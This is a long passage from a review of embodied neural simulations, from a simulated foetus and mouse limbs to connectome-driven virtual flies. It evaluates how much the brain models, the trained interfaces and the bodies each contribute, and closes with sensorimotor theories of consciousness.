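To test how learning had changed the cortex, Yamada and colleagues froze the synapses and stimulated one body part (head, arm, trunk or leg) at a time. More of the cortex responded specifically to a single part after learning in the womb. When they replayed muscle signals from whole-body movements, some places responded to the combined signals but not to those of any single part. These made up 21.1% of the responding places after learning in the womb and 32.0% after learning in the bed. The team repeated the simulations five times in each environment,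 with consistent results.

When Yamada and colleagues placed both trained cortices in the body of a newborn and moved its right arm, the cortex from the womb had more places that responded to seeing and feeling the arm together but not to either alone. They suggest that time in the womb prepares the brain for combining the senses, and that premature birth may interfere with this. The comparison is rather artificial as a model of real infants, because no simulated carer held, turned or wrapped the foetus on the bed, and the cortical model left out all developmental changes except those produced by the learning rule.

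Of the studies in this section, the one by Yamada and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that a body can change a simulated cortex, because what the cortex learned depended on where its body was. However, they describe no path from the cortex to the muscles. After a random push at the start, a model of the spinal cord generates the movements using oscillators and signals from the muscles. The spinal cord and body form a closed loop, and the cortex only receives sensory signals from it through the spinal cord.

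Work by the same laboratory suggests that the movements do not need a cortex. *Chaotic itinerancy within the coupled dynamics between a physical body* discusses an earlier model foetus with 198 muscles, which already moved in an orderly way and switched between types of movement through the interaction of its neural oscillators, body and surroundings. So if the researchers had recorded the later foetus's sensations and given the recording to an identical cortex with no body, that cortex should have learned the same things. The body matters here as a source of realistic input, so the result does not support the argument that consciousness requires acting on the world.

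### Working bodies without a simulated cortex

In *Experimental and Computational Study on Motor Control and Recovery After Stroke*, Allegra Mascaro, Falotico and colleagues (2020) built two separate things and proposed to join them later. The title and diagrams could wrongly suggest a simulated cortex recovering from a stroke while it controls a paw.

The half of the study with a body copied an experiment in which mice pull a small slide with one forelimb. The researchers had recorded fewer than 20 neurons in the motor cortex of living mice performing the task, and they replayed these spikes into a simulated spinal cord as motor commands. Because so few neurons would hardly move a limb, they made 100 copies of each and shifted the spike times slightly so that the copies would not fire in unison. The spinal neurons drove the simulated muscles, and sensors in the muscles sent signals about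 muscle length and speed back to the spinal neurons.

Every pull in the recording produced a pull in the simulation, with an average error of 13% in the slide's position. The team had adjusted the connections by hand beforehand so that the muscle activity would resemble the measured force. A more informative result is that two muscles with identical commands from the cortex behaved differently, because the spinal cord received different feedback from them. The body influenced neural activity only in the spinal cord, since the cortical spikes were a recording and could not respond to the movement.

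The stroke half had a simulated cortex but no body. One model represented brain regions as simple oscillators connected according to a mouse connectome, and reproduced changes in coordination between regions after a stroke in the motor cortex. The other was a small spiking network that imitated slow waves in the tissue around the damage. Allegra Mascaro and colleagues plan to have activity in the simulated motor regions drive the spinal cord, and to send muscle signals back to the sensory regions. They acknowledge that the advantages of embodiment in their framework are still "largely unexplored".

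The mouse in Antonietti, Geminiani and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-Inspired Spiking Neural Network Controller for a Neurorobotic Whisker System*, has a better loop but no cortex at all. The team started from a version of the Human Brain Project's virtual mouse and gave it four stiff whiskers. About 600 point neurons represent the brainstem and the nerve cells that carry touch from the whiskers. One neuron firing four times a second sets the rhythm. The force that turns a whisker depends on the firing rates of two groups of motor neurons, P for those that push it forward and R for those that pull it back:

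torque = 0.0015 × P − 0.0010 × R

When a whisker touches an object, the contact signal excites the forward group after 7.5 milliseconds and inhibits the backward group. P rises and R falls, so the whisker presses against the object instead of bouncing off. Contact thus changes the neurons' firing, which in turn changes the contact, in a loop a few synapses long.

Adding a simulated cerebellum with 2,000 granule cells allowed the mouse to learn. It received a reward for raising its head when a bar appeared on its left, and had to keep still when the bar appeared on its right. At first it raised its head every time, but it gradually learned to keep still when the bar was on the right. When the researchers made synapses in the cerebellum strengthen at a tenth of the original rate, the mouse learned more slowly and less reliably, as real mice with a comparable genetic defect had done.

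This model can move to sense things, respond to what it touches and learn from the outcome, all without a cortex. Antonietti and colleagues mention experiments in which animals learned a whisker task after surgeons had removed their primary sensory cortex. Much of the sensing and moving in real animals also happens below the cortex. So if a cortical model with a body performs a simple task, this doesn't yet show that the cortex is doing anything essential.

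### Physical robots and the question of consciousness

All the bodies described so far are simulated, apart from the robot arm outside the loop. Gerald Edelman, Jeffrey Krichmar and their colleagues at the Neurosciences Institute in California instead built wheeled robots, which they called brain-based devices, and controlled them with simulated nervous systems modelled on the anatomy of vertebrate brains. Each unit in these systems represented the average activity of a group of neurons rather than the spikes of single cells, so the models are less detailed than a network of point neurons, even when they have many units.

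Darwin VIII, which the group described in 2004, had a camera and simulated visual areas. It learned to turn towards a target with a particular combination of colour and shape among objects that shared only one of these features. Separate areas processed colour and shape, and connections in both directions between them allowed their activity to synchronise. When the researchers cut these connections, the robot could no longer reliably pick out the target. Darwin X, from 2005, also had a simulated hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation. The robot explored a room and learned to find a hidden platform using the coloured markings on the walls. Some of its hippocampal units came to respond in particular places, as neurons in a rat's hippocampus do.

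In these devices, unlike in the arm and the foetus, the robot's own movements through a real room determined what its camera saw, and the simulated brain areas helped decide those movements.

Edelman also had a theory of consciousness, in which continuous two-way signalling between areas of the cortex and thalamus plays the central part. Darwin VIII relied on this type of signalling between its visual areas, but its makers did not claim that it was conscious. They presented the robots as a way to study how brains work, since an experimenter can record every unit and cut any connection while the robot is behaving. Edelman thought researchers might one day build a conscious artefact, and he and his co-workers later argued for using brain-based devices to study consciousness. That is a much weaker claim than saying a body and two-way connections are enough for consciousness, and it seems right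 for robots with such simple units.

Other physical robots have used far smaller networks. *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI* describes a robot in a pool that approached, avoided or fled from coloured stimuli. Its network imitated the basal ganglia, with one neuron in each of three nuclei for each behaviour. Such controllers have to be small because they must run in real time. Antonietti and colleagues add that physical robots are expensive, and that other laboratories cannot easily repeat an experiment without the same machine.

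### Detail against embodiment

The table includes the two rodent models from the previous section for comparison. Its last column covers only the cortex because several of the models have a closed loop elsewhere in the nervous system.

| Model | Neurons | Neuron type | Body | Task | Does the cortex change its own input through the body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Brain Project's virtual mouse (2015) | About 200,000 | Simplified | Simulated mouse | Responding to touch | Not in the demonstration |
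| Dura-Bernal and colleagues | 512, plus 192 input units | Rule-based, single voltage | Simulated human arm, copied by a robot | Reaching a target | Yes |
| Yamada and colleagues | 2.6 million | Leaky integrate-and-fire | Simulated human foetus | Spontaneous movement | No path described |
| Allegra Mascaro and colleagues | Fewer than 20 recorded cortical neurons | Recorded spikes, with a simulated spinal cord | Simulated mouse forelimb | Pulling a slide | No |
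| Feldotto and colleagues | About 1 million | Point | Simulated mouse forelimb | Pushing a joystick | No |
| Kuniyoshi and colleagues | 176,465, plus a cerebellum | Leaky integrate-and-fire | Simulated mouse forelimb | Pushing and pulling a lever | Yes, probably weakly |
| Antonietti and colleagues | About 600, plus a cerebellum | Integrate-and-fire | Simulated mouse with four whiskers | Responding to a bar on one side only | No cortex |
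| Darwin VIII and Darwin X | Roughly 50,000 and 90,000 units | Units standing for groups of neurons | Wheeled robots | Choosing a visual target; finding a hidden platform | Yes |

None of these models uses compartmental neurons. Among the spiking models, the smallest cortex, with 512 cells, has the clearest influence on its own input.

The most detailed large models have run without bodies. The largest is the Allen Institute's simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, which used more than 145,000 of the machine's processing nodes, according to *Ученые воспроизвели кору головного мозга на компьютере* on the Russian news portal Rambler. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* lists the model's intended uses, such as following a seizure across the brain, studying how brain waves support attention, and looking for early signs of disease. The model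 can serve these purposes without a body.

Speed is an obstacle to giving such a model a body, although perhaps a smaller one than it seems. At 32 times slower than real time, the 360 seconds in which the small network learned to reach would take a little over three hours, and the 1,000 seconds of the foetus's experience would take about nine. A simulated body can be slowed to match. But each run would occupy nearly all of Fugaku, and the researchers would need many runs to find settings that work. Dura-Bernal and colleagues could search for network settings automatically because each network was small. Their complete system, including the robot, needed about 15 milliseconds for every 10 milliseconds of simulated time.

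Connecting the software is not the main difficulty. The small reaching network ran in NEURON, a simulator that neuroscientists use mostly for compartmental cell models, and the team linked it to the arm through an ordinary connection between two programs. Kuniyoshi and colleagues expect that their software could include NEURON in a simulation spread over several computers, and they say they could add realistic ion channels and the spatial structure of neurons to their simulated mouse.

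A harder problem is that a cortex cannot move a body by itself. Allegra Mascaro and colleagues put extra spinal neurons between the cortical commands and the motor neurons because there is little evidence that a rodent's cortex connects directly to its motor neurons. A cortical model with ten million neurons would need at least a spinal cord and a thalamus to exchange signals with muscles by anything like the natural route. If the modeller replaces these parts with a few formulas, the formulas may determine most of the behaviour, as they did in some of the experiments in the previous section. The extra detail in the cortex would then make little difference to what the animal does.

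Anton Arkhipov, one of the makers of the Fugaku model, warns that small models sometimes behave like the real thing for the wrong biological reasons (Popular Mechanics, relayed by Rambler). This warning applies strongly to a network that reaches a target after an automatic search has picked its settings for that purpose. Making a model larger does not remove the problem. A team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has shown that a spiking network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cortex, can run on the JUPITER supercomputer. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, quoted in Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, points out that simulating something the size of a brain is different from simulating the brain.

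The split also matters for theories of consciousness. For someone who accepts both that apical dendrites act as switches during conscious processing and that experience requires a live loop through a body, neither kind of model qualifies. The neurons in the table's embodied models have no dendrites, and the whole-cortex simulation has no body. Someone who requires only the loop could point to the reaching network or the Darwin robots, but would then have to explain why a few hundred cells and an arm should have experiences, or accept that they do.

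## Virtual animals and what controls them

Some simulated animals run, jump and groom far more convincingly than the embodied cortical models described so far. Most of them are controlled by an artificial network trained to earn rewards by moving the body or to copy a real animal, and contain no model of brain tissue.

Many recent projects combine the two approaches, using trained parts to connect a brain model to the senses and muscles. Any of these controllers can produce the same video of a walking animal, so the video does not show how much a brain model contributed, or whether there was one.

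### A rat that learned four tasks

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, built a simulated rat with the proportions of laboratory rats. It moves in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that later became an option on the Neurorobotics Platform. A controller can move the body in 38 independent ways. Some of these bend several joints at once, because simulated tendons link the segments of the spine, neck and tail. A camera on the head supplies colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. Other sensors measure the joint angles, the body's acceleration, which way is up, and contact at the paws.

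The rat had four tasks:

- run along a corridor at a target speed, jumping over gaps
- collect blue balls in a maze
- climb out of a hilly, bowl-shaped area
- find a ball, tap it with a forepaw, and tap it again 800 milliseconds later, give or take 100

A single network learned all four tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and strengthens those that led to reward. The network was not told which task it faced and had to work this out from the camera images. The team found the bowl task hardest to teach alongside the others, so they first trained a separate network on it and then nudged the shared network towards the separate network's behaviour.

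The trained virtual rat reared, climbed, ran and spun. Its movements did not exactly match those of real rats, but its stride frequency when galloping matched theirs, although the team had not trained it for this. Merel and colleagues then studied the network as if it were an animal's brain. In the part that took in images and body signals, the units' activity changed over one to ten seconds and differed from task to task. In the part that issued movements, the units' activity changed within a second and was similar when the same movement occurred in different tasks. Some of this difference comes from the design, since the team had given the two parts different jobs.

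The virtual rodent has a more complete feedback loop through its body than any of the cortical models in the previous section. Its movements determine what its camera shows, and it must use the images to earn reward. This has made it a test case for proposed indicators of consciousness, even though it has no simulated cortex.

### Copying real rats

The same group later related the virtual rodent to neural recordings from living rats. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, filmed freely moving rats with six cameras while electrodes recorded single neurons. Three rats had electrodes in the motor cortex, and three others had them in the sensorimotor striatum, a part of the basal ganglia that helps control movement. Software located 23 points on the rat's body in each frame and fitted the simulated skeleton to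 them. The team then chose 847 five-second clips and trained networks to make the virtual rat imitate the movements in them.

Each network solves an inverse dynamics problem, which means working out the forces that will move a body from its present state to a desired next state. Fifty times a second, the network receives the virtual rat's current posture, speed and sensor readings, along with the movements that the real rat made over the following 20 to 200 milliseconds (the length depends on the version). It then sets the torque, or turning force, at each of the 38 joints. If the real rat raised its head, the torques must raise the simulated head without tipping the animal over.

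The loop is closed because each movement changes the state the network receives next. However, the network determines only how the virtual rat carries out the actions set by the recording of the real rat. The earlier rodent was more independent because it chose its own way through a maze.

The networks could also copy movements that were not in the training clips, so the team could run them over all 607 hours of recordings. The team could then check whether activity in the network resembled activity in the rat's brain at the same point in the movement.

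For each recorded neuron, they fitted a formula that predicts its spikes in every 20-millisecond window. In its standard form, the formula is

λ = exp(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where λ is the expected number of spikes, the x values are the activities of the network's units at that moment, and b and the weights w are numbers fitted to that neuron. In rival versions, the x values were measurements of the rat itself, such as its joint angles, the speed of its limbs or the estimated forces. The team tested every version on data that they had not used for fitting.

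Of the measurements taken directly from the real rat, posture best predicted the activity of its neurons. The network predicted that activity better in both brain regions, even though the virtual rat's movements differed slightly from the real rat's. The best predictions came from the first layer of the part of the network that combines the planned movement with the body's current state.

Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Author Correction* that a bug had made them discard many good neurons. The corrected analysis includes 2,654 neurons from the striatum instead of 1,249, and 1,177 from the motor cortex instead of 843, but the findings did not change.

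For a second comparison, which did not need a formula for each neuron, the team sorted the rats' behaviour into types, such as walking, rearing and grooming, and calculated the average pattern of neural activity for each. They then measured how much each pattern differed from every other, and did the same for the network. If walking and slow ambling produce similar patterns in the rat while grooming produces a very different one, a good model should show the same relationships. The network matched the brain better than the measurements of movement did. Networks that imitated rats better also resembled the brain more, and in the original analysis imitation quality accounted for roughly half of the variation in resemblance between networks.

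None of this required the network to copy any cortical wiring. The best versions used long short-term memory units, a standard component in machine learning, and had no cortical layers, cell types or spikes. A network can therefore show activity like that of motor cortex because it has learned a similar job with a similar body, so similar activity is not enough to conclude that the network is built like the tissue. The same network predicted activity in both the motor cortex and the striatum, which have very different anatomy, so the match cannot establish which of them it models.

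Aldarondo and colleagues draw a more limited conclusion, that activity in both regions is consistent with the computation of inverse dynamics. As controls, they trained one network to predict the result of an action and another to forecast the sequence of movements, and neither matched the brain activity as well as the inverse dynamics network did. They also concede that some combination of ordinary movement measurements should predict the neurons' activity equally well, because their network computes its output from the body's desired movements.

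In their experiment most relevant to embodiment, they trained new networks to control virtual rats with between half and twice the normal mass, or with heads that were too light or too heavy. Many of these networks were worse at both imitating movement and predicting the recorded neurons. This suggests that a realistic body helps make a controller's activity realistic, which the simulated arm in the previous section could not show. But networks that imitate badly also resemble the brain less when the body is normal, so the wrong body may have reduced the resemblance simply by making the task harder.

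### A spinal circuit with identified cell types

Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, gave an improved version of the same rat body a controller with known anatomy. It represents circuits in the spinal cord that produce walking. Each leg has one unit for bending and one for stretching, which inhibit each other so that they alternate. Other units link the legs and represent types of spinal neuron that researchers can remove in living mice. Each unit represents an average level of activity and does not produce individual spikes.

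The team fixed the circuit that generates the rhythm and trained only the parts around it, which handle signals from the body and distribute commands to the joints. The rat was rewarded mainly for moving at a target speed and had no recordings to copy. It learned to stand, walk, trot and bound (a gait in which the left and right legs move together). Although it had trained only at fixed speeds, it changed from one gait to the next when the commanded speed rose. As in real rats, the feet spent less time on the ground at higher speeds, while the time in the air hardly changed. Ordinary networks without the spinal anatomy earned a similar or lower reward in the same body and had unnatural postures and gaits, so the anatomy made this rat's movement more natural, as imitation had done for the previous rat.

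The team also tested four ways of turning the circuit's output into movement. In the most successful one, a joint has two opposing springs whose strength the circuit controls:

τ = a₁k₁(q₁ − q) + a₂k₂(q₂ − q)

Here τ is the torque at the joint, q is its current angle, q₁ and q₂ are the angles towards which the two springs pull, k₁ and k₂ are their maximum stiffnesses, and a₁ and a₂ are the muscle activations that the circuit sends. If the springs pull towards 60 and −60 degrees, both stiffnesses are 1 and both activations are 0.5, the torque is −q, so the joint settles at zero and resists any push away from it. With both activations at 0.1, the torque is −0.2q, so the joint still settles at zero but is a fifth as stiff. Activations of 0.6 and 0.4 move the resting angle to 12 degrees.

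This arrangement earned the most reward and followed the target speed most closely. The circuit did worst when it set the torques directly, and the legs moved in a disorganised way. The rhythm circuit was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the interface. No one made this kind of comparison with the cortical models above, for which researchers wrote the transfer functions by hand.

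Researchers can test a model with identified cell types more strictly than by watching it walk, because they can remove the same type from the model and the animal and compare the effects. In mice, removing the neurons called V0v abolishes trotting, and also removing those called V0d leaves bounding as the only coordinated gait. When Bhattasali and colleagues silenced both types in the model, it switched from trotting to bounding. They also predicted that trotting would survive until only about 35% of these neurons' activity remained and would give way to bounding by about 10%. No one has yet checked this in animals. The rhythm circuit builds on earlier models without a body that responded similarly, but this result shows that the effect survives when the circuit has to move a heavy, unstable rat.

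The model's steps are too long at medium speeds, and its knees and elbows bend too little when the legs swing forward. Bhattasali and colleagues also say that existing data cannot determine the strengths of the connections. But trotting remained the main gait when they added large random errors to the strengths in the rhythm circuit.

This rat has no cortex, so it provides no direct evidence about cortical simulation. It does show that natural-looking walking is possible without a cortex or a real animal to copy.

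### The brain of a fly in the body of a fly

Fruit flies come closest to having a simulated whole brain in a simulated body. Researchers have mapped the roughly 140,000 neurons of an adult fly's brain and about 50 million connections between them, but they have not mapped the whole brain of any mammal in this way.

*Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* presents a simulated fly with 67 rigid parts that walks and flies realistically. Its controller is a neural network that was trained to mimic real flies and does not use a connectome.

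In March 2026 the neurotechnology company Eon Systems claimed to have "uploaded" a fly's brain, and posted a video of the animal moving through a virtual world. In the original text, which Human Progress reposted, the company promised "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". In the video, the fly steers towards food by taste, stops to clean dust off itself, walks on and starts to eat.

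Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which the company published soon afterwards, explains how the fly works. The brain is an existing model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, made of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Every neuron in it has the same properties, and the strength of each connection is the number of synapses multiplied by one constant for the whole brain. The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and also came from earlier work. The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds:

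1. If a leg touches something sweet, the program activates the taste neurons of that leg in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the activity spreads along the mapped connections.
3. The program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the fly's nerve cord. A few pairs control steering, one type controls forward speed, and others start grooming. It reads feeding from a motor neuron of the mouthparts.
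4. Ready-made controllers, which had learned to walk by imitating real flies, turn these few signals into movements of the legs.
5. The fly's new position determines which sensory neurons the program activates next.

The walking controllers, not the brain model, coordinate the six legs and keep the body upright. Eon fed the output of a separate model of the fly's visual system into the brain model, but the company calls these signals somewhat "decorative" because they hardly affect behaviour. The team chose by hand how strongly each stimulus excites the sensory neurons and how much each descending neuron changes speed or direction.

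The brain model does contribute something, however. The routes from the sugar neurons to the mouthparts and from the antennae to the grooming neurons come from the measured wiring, not from Eon. Laboratory experiments have confirmed most of the predictions that Shiu's model made about feeding and grooming, but the model made them without a body. The body adds a feedback loop, in which the fly walks towards the sugar and so changes what it tastes.

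Among other things, Eon left out the fly's own loop between brain and body. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* used a connectome of both the brain and the nerve cord and found that the neurons driving each body part respond mainly to sensory cells in the same part. Long-range signals to and from the brain link these local loops. A model with only a brain lacks the local loops, so its builders have to replace them. Eon used a trained controller.

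Eon's explanation is much more modest than its announcement. The company does not regard the fly as proof that wiring alone produces the animal's behaviour, and it says learning, hunger, hormones and arousal are among the things largely missing. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

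### The brain of a worm in the body of a fly

Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and their team at the University of Washington replied within about two weeks with a deliberately absurd model. *The digital sphinx* uses the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and no legs, as the brain of a simulated fly. Signals from the fly's body enter the worm network, whose connections stay fixed. A trained network then converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. After reinforcement learning, the fly walked realistically.

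The worm's wiring evolved to bend a legless body, so it cannot contain instructions for walking on six legs. Brunton and her team argue that the trained network did all the learning, and that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well in place of the worm's. They compare this to reservoir computing, in which a fixed network mixes its inputs in complicated ways and only the final readout learns. Even an arbitrary mixture contains enough information about the legs for the readout to find a useful combination. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who was not on the team, told The Transmitter that about 300 neurons are enough for this.

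The reviewers for the journal eLife agreed with the warning but found gaps in the evidence. One noted that the team had claimed a random network would do as well without testing one, and asked for three controls: a random network, a shuffled worm connectome, and some other simple system in place of the worm's brain. Another noted that worms crawl in a rhythmic wave, so the worm network might supply a rhythm that the trained part adapts to the legs. A third doubted that the model was meaningless, because a fly's walking also depends on circuits that generate a rhythm. This reviewer suspected that the result would be harder to repeat with behaviour that is not rhythmic, such as navigating by sight.

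The third reviewer also asked how the team could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they had not known from the start. With a fly connectome in the middle, the same walking would have looked like a success. This is the strongest reason to treat the chimera as a warning, and it holds even if the worm's rhythm did help.

The chimera is a less exact criticism of Eon because the two flies work differently. In the chimera, a trained network can combine signals from the worm's motor neurons in any way. In Eon's fly, a few hand-picked neurons send simple commands to controllers that can already make the body walk. Eon's brain model therefore deserves even less credit for the walking than the worm does in the chimera. But the objection is weaker against Eon's account of which behaviour occurs when, because a random network would be unlikely to make sugar activate the feeding neuron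 and dust activate the grooming neurons.

The worm–fly chimera also raises a problem for some embodiment-based theories of consciousness. Its movements change its sensory input, and it has learned to use that input to stay on its feet. If a theory requires only this feedback loop and skill in using it, the chimera seems to meet that requirement as well as a faithful simulation of a fly would. Defenders of such a theory could reply that walking is too simple a skill, or that the skill belongs to the trained network and not to the worm's brain. With either reply, they would have to say which part of the system would have the experience.

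Brunton and Tuthill do not reject connectome models in general. With Pugliese, Chou and other colleagues, they simulated a fly connectome to find a circuit that produces the walking rhythm by itself (*Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, 2025). The wiring map is useful here because researchers can use it to search for a specific circuit and then look for that circuit in the animal.

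### Flies that play video games

A second connectome, of a male fly's whole central nervous system, led to many amateur projects in September 2026. The map, described in Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome*, includes the nerve cord as well as the brain, which gives a simulation a much more natural route to the muscles. Within days, videos circulated of virtual flies playing Doom and Beat Saber, working in Minecraft or controlling robots.

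In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) checked the demonstrations whose source he could find and reports that most do not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly acknowledged that it had trained too long on one song and could not play others, so it hardly used what it saw. Other projects placed a very flexible trained network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself through training, and Mineault thinks the connectome "is beside the point" in those cases. He considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem. He also states flatly that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious.

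Training a connectome-based model is tempting because the connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes, or how the receiving neuron responds. Researchers have to guess, measure or fit these values. Fitting them to behaviour is convenient, but it makes good behaviour weaker evidence that the original wiring was responsible.

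At least one hobbyist has built a loop in which a body sends signals back to the simulated neurons. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) presents a simulation of all 166,700 neurons in the male fly connectome, with a webcam for eyes and a small walking machine for legs. Motion sensors on the machine feed the neurons that give a fly its sense of balance and leg position. A home graphics card computes 20 milliseconds of fly time in about 14 milliseconds, so this simulation of a whole nervous system, built from point neurons, can keep up with a physical body. It avoids the trade-off between detail and real time that Falotico and colleagues described, but only because a fly has few neurons and the model of each is simple.

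The neurons control little of the walking. The program adds up the activity of the leg motor neurons on each side and converts the totals into one speed for the left legs and another for the right. The machine's mechanical linkage, copied from the wind-driven *Strandbeest* sculptures, determines the gait.

### Controls that separate the brain from its interface

The simplest check is to replace the brain model with a randomly connected network, retrain the interface in the same way, and compare the results. If the random network does equally well, the behaviour is not evidence that the measured wiring matters. Cowley recommended this control in response to the chimera, and Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter that, without published details, it was unclear whether Eon's model was any more accurate than a random network.

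Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran comparisons of this sort in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. They built a controller whose connections came from the fly's brain connectome, and used training to set the properties of each neuron and the links to the senses and joints. The controller first learned to copy an ordinary network that could already walk and fly, and then improved through reward. They gave the same training to a shuffled version of the connectome, a network with random connections, and an ordinary layered network with more adjustable parameters. The table gives the average error in the fly's direction, in degrees.

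| Controller | Walking straight at 2 cm per second | Walking at 3 cm per second with a fast turn |
|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 4.96 | 8.29 |
| Shuffled connectome | 7.84 | 13.55 |
| Random connections | 12.11 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.76 | 13.90 |

The controller with the fly's real wiring performed best in every condition and learned faster. This is evidence that something in the wiring suits the control of a fly's body, but not that the controller works as a fly's brain does. Training determined every neuron's properties, and Jin and colleagues gave many synapses the wrong sign by treating the transmitter glutamate as excitatory, although it often inhibits in a fly's brain.

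Their shuffle kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs the same. A program can do this by swapping the ends of two connections, so that A to B and C to D become A to D and C to B. But if A is a smell neuron and D sends commands to the legs, the swap creates a direct connection from smelling to moving.

Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, measured these shortcuts in a simplified fly connectome, where 0.012% of the smell system's output went straight to the neurons that command movement. After either of two standard shuffles of the wiring, the share was 10.6% to 10.7%, nearly 900 times as much. Park then let simulated flies with real or shuffled wiring evolve for 600 generations while they searched for food. The real wiring had no detectable advantage in average success over the whole run, which was the main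 measure, and it did slightly worse than both shuffled versions in the last test under common conditions.

A shortcut from smell to movement may well help a creature that only has to find food. Park's shuffled flies were in one sense an unfair control, because they had a shortcut that the real fly lacks. Jin and colleagues' shuffled network may also have had shortcuts, but if so they did not help it walk. Park recommends that researchers report how directly the senses connect to movement in both the real and the shuffled network. A better shuffle could also keep those routes the same and rearrange only the connections in between.

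Falotico and colleagues suggested comparing a robot's simulated brain with an ordinary control program in the same body, and this comparison would be useful for virtual animals too. For Eon's fly, the experimenter could replace the simulated brain with a short list of rules, such as "turn towards the sweeter side", and see whether anyone could tell the difference from the video.

Comparing performance is a limited control, because a network can outperform a shuffled copy and still be a poor model of an animal. Removing a cell type, as Bhattasali and colleagues did with the spinal neurons, tests whether the model makes a specific mistake that the real animal also makes. The test is fair only if the experimenter does not retrain the model afterwards, because training could hide the damage.

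The most direct approach is to avoid training. In October 2026, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* reported on a simulation of a fly's brain and nerve cord, built from a map of their connections and run in a closed loop with a simulated body, without fitting to behaviour. The aim was to record where the wiring reproduces known biology and where it fails to. The researchers also added a learning rule to the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that stores memories of smells. Under this rule, dopamine weakens certain synapses while the fly looks for food. The simulated fly's response to a smell then shifted from approach to avoidance. Because the researchers supplied the rule, the wiring alone did not produce this learned behaviour.

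## Sensorimotor theories: perceiving as a skill of acting

Many scientists think the brain builds an internal picture of the scene, and that a person sees when this picture becomes active. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, the psychologist O'Regan and the philosopher Noë (2001) argue that this doesn't explain why activity in certain neurons should feel like anything, or why activity in one region should feel like seeing and activity in another like hearing. They propose that "seeing is a way of acting". In their view, a person sees by exploring their surroundings with a practical grasp of how sensory input changes as they move. They call these regular changes sensorimotor contingencies.

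If they are right, what an isolated simulation lacks is an activity.

### What a perceiver has to master

O'Regan and Noë imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel by remote control after a sea monster has mixed up the cables. The lights and dials no longer make sense, but the engineers can recover by pressing levers and watching what changes. The brain is in a similar position, because nothing about a spike from the eye marks it as visual. The input is visual because of the way it changes with movement. It goes blank when the person blinks and spreads outwards when the person walks forward. Blinking doesn't affect the input from the ears, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other.

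Other contingencies depend on the object. When someone looking at the middle of a long, straight horizontal line moves their eyes upwards, the line's image on the retina becomes a curve, and the strip of cortex that responds to it becomes thinner and bends. If the eyes move along the line, almost nothing changes, because each receptor that was on the line's image is still on it. This would be true even if the optic nerve were scrambled, so a brain can use the rule to recognise a straight line whatever code its neurons use. A simulated cortex could use the same rule, because moving the camera along the line would leave the input almost the same even if a transfer function assigned the camera's pixels to neurons in an arbitrary order.

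Their example for touch, from the neuroscientist Donald MacKay, is a blind person holding a bottle. If the hand stays still, the skin's receptors adapt and soon send very little. The person still feels a whole bottle because the nervous system is prepared for what would happen if the hand moved. Sliding it would produce the feel of smooth glass, moving it up would bring the fingers closer together around the neck, and moving it down would bring them to the rough edge of the label.

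This preparation is practical knowledge, which people usually cannot put into words. Few could describe how the image of a curved surface distorts as they move their head, but most people notice when a new pair of glasses changes the distortion. The knowledge must also be in use, so a person who has know-how for thousands of objects sees a bottle only while using the part that applies to bottles.

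Even this is not enough for awareness. A driver deep in conversation can adjust to the red car ahead without noticing that it is red. According to O'Regan and Noë, the driver becomes aware of the colour when using mastery of it to think, plan or speak. They extend this condition to "a creature (or a machine for that matter)", so a simulation could in principle satisfy it.

### From a missing loop to a missing skill

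Someone who accepts the theory could argue for giving cortical simulations a body as follows.

1. To perceive something consciously is to exercise mastery of the sensorimotor contingencies that apply to it.
2. A system can exercise this mastery only if its own movements change its sensory input, or would change it if the system moved.
3. Nothing that an isolated cortical simulation does can change its input.
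4. An isolated cortical simulation therefore does not perceive anything consciously.
5. In a closed loop, the simulation's output moves a body and so changes its input.
6. A cortical simulation in a closed loop therefore has what the isolated one lacked, and perceives consciously.

The fourth statement follows from the first three. It applies even to the rat cortex model that Isbister and colleagues drove with recordings from awake animals.

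The sixth statement does not follow. In the second statement, a loop is necessary for exercising the mastery, but the argument then treats it as sufficient. A thermostat also has a closed loop, since its output warms the room and so changes its next reading, but hardly anyone thinks that it feels the cold.

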